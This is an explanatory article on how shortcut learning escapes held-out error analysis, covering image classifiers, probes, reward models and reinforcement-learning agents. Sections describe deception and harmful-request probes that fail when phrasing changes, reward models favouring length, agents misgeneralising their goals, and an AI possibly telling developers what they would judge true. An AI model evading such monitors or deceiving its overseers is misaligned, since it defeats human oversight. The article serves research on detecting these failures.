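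A model that ignores captions would give the same answer before and after the rewrite. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI examples with both sentences, answered about 73% of the rewritten examples correctly, so it clearly used the captions. But it scored 91% on the ordinary test set, and only 42% on the examples whose label had changed from "might be true" to "definitely true". Difficult rewrites may explain some of the drop, but Srikanth and Rudinger acknowledge that cues in the unchanged sentence probably still overrode the caption in some cases. They had to edit the inputs to measure how far the model relied on a shortcut that the partial-input test had exposed.

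### Explanations and unknown artefacts

Developers often hope to find out whether a trained model relies on a shortcut by using explanation software, which indicates what influenced the model's predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds. Feature attribution scores each pixel's relevance to a prediction and displays the scores as a heat map. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, such as stripes. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

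The researchers needed models whose shortcuts they already knew. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same artefact to images that the trained model had assigned to other classes. If the model switched more than 85% of these to the artefact's class, they counted it as relying on the artefact. They also trained clean models, which switched fewer than 10%.

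When the researchers knew what to look for, heat maps and concept activation both detected the tag and the stripes, but neither worked well for the blur. A developer who doesn't know about the artefact may have only ordinary images to explain, and won't have defined the right concept. In that situation, the scores for ordinary concepts were statistically indistinguishable between clean models and models that relied on an artefact. Heat maps also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag in models that did not depend on it.

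Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who did not know about the artefacts gave the unreliable classifier a median rating of 4 without explanations. With any of the three kinds of explanation, the median was 3, the middle of the scale, so the explanations raised only some doubt. Even among participants who knew about the artefacts, only those shown concept activation explanations rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

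The heat maps contained more information than people could use. On ordinary images, maps from models that relied on the tag were only weakly similar to maps from clean models for three of the four attribution methods, scoring between 0.32 and 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical. But the differences didn't point to the tag. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether a classifier could use such differences. For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their explanations, using 70 models from each group, and tested it on the remaining 30 from each.

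Its accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%, depending on the artefact, the images and the kind of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. On one set of shapes, it was at least 98% accurate with heat maps, even for images without the artefact from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no sign in those maps that a person might use.

This answers the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown shortcut, but it doesn't show a developer how to find the shortcut. Building the 200 models required knowing each artefact, whereas the developer has one model and nothing to compare it with. Later work has not solved this problem. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that such explanations are still valuable, but one of the objections it has to answer is that they fail to detect spurious correlations. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation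 Is a Form of Evaluation*, still describe detecting these correlations as a significant challenge for current methods.

Even an analyst who could watch every unit in a network would still face part of this difficulty. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data include no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. Some unit in the network becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The unit might represent "male", or it might represent "doctor", which would be a biased basis for choosing a gender. Both interpretations fit every training sentence equally well, and only a sentence that separates them, such as one about a female doctor, could show which is right. An analyst who examines the network's internals using only data from the training distribution can therefore be as unable to distinguish the two as one who examines its errors.

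### Reading concepts from the weights

One way around this tie is to use names from a model that learned them elsewhere. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, do this with a method called BEE. It relies on the shared space of CLIP or a similar model, where "firemen" and "fire truck" have separate positions even if the two always appear together in the developer's images. The procedure for images is as follows:

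1. Create a classifier with one list of weights per class. Its score for a class is the product of those weights with the image's embedding. Start the weights for each class at the embedding of the class's name, such as "fire truck".
2. Train the classifier on the labelled images. The weights move toward whatever helps to predict each class, including shortcuts.
3. Caption the training images with another model and extract key phrases from the captions. These are the candidate concepts.
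4. Remove every concept that is related to a class, using a language model, the dictionary database WordNet, or both.
5. Rank the remaining concepts for each class by their similarity to its trained weights, and keep those above an automatically chosen cut-off.

If *w*ₖ is the list of weights for class *k* and *e*(*c*) the embedding of concept *c*, the score in the last step is

*w*ₖ · *e*(*c*) − minⱼ *w*ⱼ · *e*(*c*)

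where the second term is the concept's similarity to the class it resembles least. Suppose that "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to the weights for "fire truck" and −0.05 to those of its least similar class. It scores 0.35. "Daylight", with similarities of 0.20 and 0.15, scores only 0.05 because it suits every class about equally.

B2T needs misclassified images, but BEE's ranking does not use them. BEE can therefore connect firemen with fire trucks even if the two never appear apart in the data.

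However, the score depends on the final weights, not on how far training moved them. "Firemen" was presumably close to "fire truck" in CLIP's space before this training began, so a high rank may partly reflect what CLIP learned from the web. Păduraru and colleagues concede that they can't formally separate that influence from the effect of the later training. The ranking therefore only identifies possible shortcuts, which they had to test on new images.

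### Firemen and a peafowl

BEE listed firemen as a suspect for the ImageNet class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked by hand that each picture matched its description. They did the same for two other suspects.

| Pictures | Correct | Classified as the suspected class |
|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 100.0% | 0.0% |
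| Peafowl with firemen | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Same breed near shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |
| Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | 0.0% |
| Same breed on the lap of a man reading a newspaper | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |

The generator created each picture from scratch, so the pictures with and without firemen are not counterfactual pairs. A second subject also makes a picture harder to classify, so the drop in accuracy overstates the effect of the shortcut. The share of pictures misclassified as the suspected class is better evidence. For the peafowl, these misclassifications account for nearly all of the errors, but when shrimp and pasta were added, the model assigned more than half of the misclassified pictures to classes other than lobster.

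The size of the effect also depends on the pictures. In a smaller check with a different generator, accuracy fell from 100% to 50% on 20 pictures of a peafowl with a firefighter. The model labeled every picture it got wrong "fire truck". The researchers say that real news photographs gave similar results.

Other ImageNet classifiers, trained without CLIP, also did worse when firemen were present, which suggests that the association comes at least partly from ImageNet. All the listed models recognised the peafowl on its own 100% of the time. With firemen, one published version of ResNet-50 scored 30.1% and another 80.1%, while some larger networks stayed above 99%. The association is in the training images for all of them, so a developer who found it there would still not have known which networks depended on it.

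BEE's success rate is unknown because these tests cover only three of the 368,170 candidate concepts on the filtered list for ImageNet. In medical notes about chest X-rays, BEE flagged "chest examination" as a cue for "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note made the classifier miss only about 2% more of the notes that reported a finding, so a highly ranked concept can have a small effect.

### Training without counterexamples

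Păduraru and colleagues also used BEE where error analysis has no counterexamples to examine. They removed every counterexample from the Waterbirds training data, leaving waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. They then trained classifiers in several ways and measured each one's accuracy on the group of test images where it was lowest.

| Training method | Waterbirds | Celebrity hair colour | Offensive comments |
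|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| GroupDRO | 38.9% | 8.1% | 18.7% |
| Penalty on random unrelated concepts | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

GroupDRO, which gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss, could not help here because the data no longer contained the groups that contradict the shortcut. The penalty makes each listed concept about equally similar to every class's weights, so that "lake", for example, no longer favours waterbirds. On Waterbirds and the comments, penalizing random concepts helped much less than penalizing BEE's, which is good evidence that BEE had found concepts the classifier used.

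Even so, 57.9% is not much better than guessing between two kinds of bird, and the gain for hair colour was negligible. Someone who can name a shortcut still doesn't have the missing training examples. The researchers could measure the improvement only because the test data still contained the groups they had removed from training.

### Who decides what is unrelated

Before BEE ranks concepts, it filters out those that can't count as shortcuts. The WordNet rule removes words for more general or more specific versions of a class, so for birds it removes "animal" and "pelican". The rule alone would leave "beak" as a possible shortcut for recognising a bird. Păduraru and colleagues used only this rule for ImageNet, but added a language model on the smaller datasets. From the phrase "yellow and black bird standing", Llama 3.1 kept only "standing", while GPT-3.5 kept "yellow and black standing".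 Llama's version seems better because plumage is part of what distinguishes one bird from another, but that is again a judgement about the task. In a test on Waterbirds, replacing Llama with GPT-3.5 lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, from 50.3% to 49.5%.

The filter can also miss shortcuts, because concepts absent from the generated captions are never ranked, and CLIP's embeddings may lose fine detail such as slight differences in sharpness. BEE would therefore be poor at finding the traces that networks used to recognise hospitals from almost any part of an X-ray.

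Some of the concepts BEE lists as spurious are open to dispute. For offensive comments, the list includes "hate" and "troll", which many people would want a classifier to use. For waterbirds, it includes "swimming", which is a shortcut only if the developer wants the model to classify birds by anatomy. Adebayo and colleagues state that deciding what is spurious requires domain expertise. More data of the same kind can't settle the question because, by Lin and colleagues' theorem, the same inputs and labels fit processes with different stable features.

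Even after someone finds the feature a model relies on, it can be hard to decide whether that feature is a shortcut. On the TORGO recordings, Jouaiti and Ma found that a classifier for dysarthria relied most on features related to loudness. They suspect a shortcut, because loudness depends on the microphone's position and settings. But they also note that dysarthria often makes people speak at an inappropriate volume. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how far each speaker sat from the microphone, or recording both groups again with the same settings.

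## Probes, reward models and learned goals

Developers tested the classifiers discussed so far on data they had split off from a labelled dataset. Language models and game-playing agents can also learn shortcuts, but their developers often test them in other ways. Whether error analysis misses those shortcuts depends on what replaces the held-out data and how often the shortcuts fail there.

### Probes for harmful requests

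A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Probes take little compute to train, and developers hope to use them to monitor which requests a model receives and whether its replies are deceptive. As with any other classifier, error analysis on held-out data misses a probe's shortcuts when they raise test accuracy.

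Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Each dataset combined a collection of harmful requests with a collection of harmless ones, using up to 500 examples from each, and the researchers held out 20% for testing. Accuracy on the held-out requests was above 98% in every combination. For the language model Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful collection scored 99.4% on held-out requests, but 0.0% on HarmBench and 1.2% on AdvBench, two collections it had not trained on.

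The held-out test could hardly have warned anyone. It had at most 200 requests, so 99.4% accuracy means about one mistake.

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, but the probe called nearly all of them harmless. It correctly called 89.8% of the requests in an unseen harmless collection harmless. On an even mix of that collection and HarmBench, it would have been right about 45% of the time. Probes for other combinations of language model and training data did better, but none of the 14 probes identified more than 31% of HarmBench requests or 44% of AdvBench requests as harmful.

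The two labels came from different collections, so any difference in style between the collections predicted the label, as in many of the COVID-19 datasets. To measure how well wording alone predicted the label, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or short word sequences. Most were over 95% accurate on held-out requests. Like a partial-input test, this shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the probes used it.

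The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the requests with something harmless while preserving the grammar and length. A probe that detects harm should classify the edited requests as harmless. In a further test, GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless versions. The table gives accuracy for probes trained on AdvBench.

| Language model | Original test data | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
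|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged at least 73% of the harmless requests that had the original phrasing, and far fewer after the phrasing changed. This is good evidence that they relied on phrasing, though the results in the last column need a control because GPT-4o's rewording might make any request resemble the harmless training examples. Testing the probes on reworded versions of the original harmful requests would show whether they still flagged them.

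Phrasing may not explain the whole collapse on HarmBench and AdvBench, since new collections can be unfamiliar in many ways at once. In a simplified plot of the activations, requests from unseen collections formed separate clusters, and a probe's outputs that far from its training examples may be close to arbitrary. Difficulty and bad labels are unlikely explanations, because when Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether each request was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on both collections.

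### Probes for deception

Probes for deception have a similar problem. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the language model's activations which instruction the model received. On ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies, the standard version had a mean AUC of 0.689 and scored 0.374 on one of them, worse than guessing. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

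The near-perfect scores are also held-out scores, so they may partly reflect shortcuts specific to each dataset. They are not enough to establish that the activations contain a clear signal of deception that the first probe missed.

Another explanation, from Natarajan and colleagues, is that deception takes several forms. Lying under social pressure may look different in the activations from concealing an ability. If so, the feature the probe is meant to detect changes between datasets, and a drop in accuracy need not indicate a shortcut. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean AUC to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results.

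Yoo and Skapars (2026) found in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* that a probe can fail even when its training data would support a better one. They trained a probe on role-played deception by Llama 3.1 8B, and it had AUCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three other datasets. They then broke the activations down into principal components, the directions in which the training data vary most, and used labelled examples from the other datasets to search for components that transferred well. The two lower AUCs rose to about 0.93 and 0.83 when the probe used only 8 to 15 of these components, with weights still learned from the role-play data.

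Ordinary training had given more weight to other components. Selecting the components with the most weight in the original probe did not help. A language model did better when it read descriptions of the components and guessed which would carry over. Its selection closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25% on the other, without any labels from the new datasets.

When two features always occur together in training data, it is partly predictable which one a classifier will learn. In exploratory experiments from 2026 with a small language model, the training passages differed in two features at once, such as Spanish code versus English prose. Test passages separated the features, for instance with code in English. A single strength score for each of 37 features was enough to predict which of two features the classifier would learn. For pairs not used to set the scores, the prediction was right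 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models.

The language of the passage was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. A developer who collects examples of lies that share a stylistic quirk may therefore end up with a detector for the quirk. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped the fine-tuned models but barely affected the probes.

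### Reward models and the longer answer

A reward model scores a chatbot's replies. Developers train it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, where a label marks the reply a person preferred, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. If people tend to prefer longer replies, perhaps because these are often more complete, length predicts the label in both the training pairs and test pairs from the same collection, so a reward model that relies on length will have higher test accuracy.

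Length has many counterexamples, though, because people often prefer the shorter reply. Anyone who thinks of splitting the test pairs by length can measure the effect. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as

accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

The paper also examines a related cue, how informative an answer seems, in models that judge answers to questions about images. These judges do the same job as a reward model. In one benchmark, the answer that seemed more informative was the worse one in 32% of pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers removed pairs until it was the worse one in 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. A judge that always chose the more informative-seeming answer, whatever the image showed, would score 68% on the original benchmark and 50%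 on the balanced one, so the cue alone could account for most of the judges' success.

Error analysis can find such a cue, since nearly a third of the pairs are counterexamples. But people disagree about which reply is better, so an analyst may attribute an error rate of one in three to noisy labels.

A test set made only of counterexamples removes the ambiguity. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one from real comparisons by selecting pairs in which the person rejected a reply that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favoured the longer reply would score zero. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares the scores that reward models give to a concise correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer to the same school mathematics question. An older model scored the long correct answers higher than the concise ones, while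 some of the newest models did the reverse, which suggests that attempts to remove the bias can go too far.

Correcting a reward model is harder than correcting a classifier because the chatbot's replies change in response to the scores. In a common form of this training, the ideal result is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(score/β)

where a smaller β lets the chatbot move further from its starting point. Suppose that 5% of its replies sound very confident, that the reward model gives each of these one extra point, and that β is 0.5. The extra point multiplies their relative probability by e², or about 7.4, and confident replies rise from 5% to 28% of the total. A preference that affects few of the test pairs can thus have a large effect on what the chatbot writes.

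In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that no score on a fixed test distribution can always show whether a correction for length works as intended, shifts the chatbot toward some other unwanted feature, or makes its replies worse. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every test reply, because the outcomes differ in the replies that the chatbot gives after training. Testing those new replies, and measuring features besides length, can separate the outcomes.

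Lamparth and colleagues subtracted points for length while training a small Llama model. Its replies became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and stayed the same on a multiple-choice test. Confidence and accuracy did not change in runs without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out such a side effect.

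### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the video game CoinRun to test agents on levels they had not trained on. The character starts at the far left, has to avoid obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. New levels have new obstacles, so they expose an agent that has memorised its training levels. But the coin is always in the same place, so an agent that heads for the coin and one that just heads right can take the same actions and get the same perfect score. An analyst who replayed any lost levels would find collisions with obstacles, which don't show whether the agent was heading for the coin.

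In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

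To test whether the agent had learned "go to the wall" rather than "go right", the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials. However, the part of the system that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had apparently learned different shortcuts from the same levels.

Even after the coin has moved, a raw score can make the failure look like partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy of moving and jumping to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Avoiding obstacles could explain the small difference. Recordings also showed the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

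Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that ignored the coin still ran into it about as often as the crude policy did, it would lose less than 1% of all levels by missing the coin, which an analyst could easily overlook. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But rare counterexamples don't always help. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using location as a cue until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

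Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a small share of counterexamples in training may not be enough to rule out a wrong goal. Suppose scores in each level can range from 0 to 1, and pursuing the wrong goal can lower the agent's score only in a share α of the training levels. An agent with the wrong goal then falls short of the best average score by at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, such an agent can meet the stopping criterion. For example, suppose α and ε are both 1%, but the wrong goal lowers the score by at least 0.5 in 90% of the levels the agent meets in use. The agent could then lose more than 0.45 on average. The theorem establishes only that training can produce such an agent.

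One proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary will choose levels where the coin is somewhere else. An agent within ε of the best possible result against the ideal adversary is also within ε of the best score on any mix of the available levels. The method requires a simulator that can produce levels that expose the shortcut, and a reward that is correct in those levels. In experiments with simple grid worlds, current versions of the method were more robust than standard training but still sometimes failed.

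When several cues fit the reward, a developer can also measure which one an agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such tests to agents trained on one goal and then another.

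Honesty can be as hard to identify from behaviour as the goal of reaching the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather. Its developers have measurements of temperature, rain and wind, but not of sunshine. The system might report its own best estimate, or it might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both kinds of system get full marks on every question the developers can check, but they may differ on sunshine. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Like the proof from identical outputs, this proof leaves open whether training favours one system in practice and whether inspecting the internals could tell them apart.

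### Benchmarks and errors after release

For a general language model, it is hard even to say what it would mean for held-out data to come from the training distribution. Developers train such a model on an enormous collection of text, then on sample answers, some of them from earlier models, and then with rewards. The usual tests are benchmarks built by other people. These may share a given regularity with the training data, so a good score does not necessarily rule out a shortcut. Benchmarks can also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* found surface patterns that predict the preferred answer in RewardBench2, a standard test for reward models.

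Errors that users run into after release come from the conditions in which people use the model, which can differ from those in the held-out data. If a shortcut has stopped working under those conditions, the logs will contain counterexamples to it, and the same search for slices that found nothing in the held-out data can succeed.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff discovered this by checking the model's verbal habits after users complained that it was overfamiliar, not because an evaluation score had fallen. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's release. Staff later noticed that conversations with an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins,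 or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other conversations.

This slice led OpenAI to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same problem without them. The use of these words also spread to conversations without the personality. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and many examples turned up in its training data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option, but it mentioned the creatures even more than its predecessor.

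Users can complain about goblins because they see them. But when a probe classifies a harmful request as harmless, the request triggers no alert, and a clinic that accepts an incorrect "benign" result for a skin lesion may not learn of the mistake for months. Error logs therefore tend to miss failures that nobody notices at the time. A developer has to check a random sample of the cases that drew no complaint to find them.
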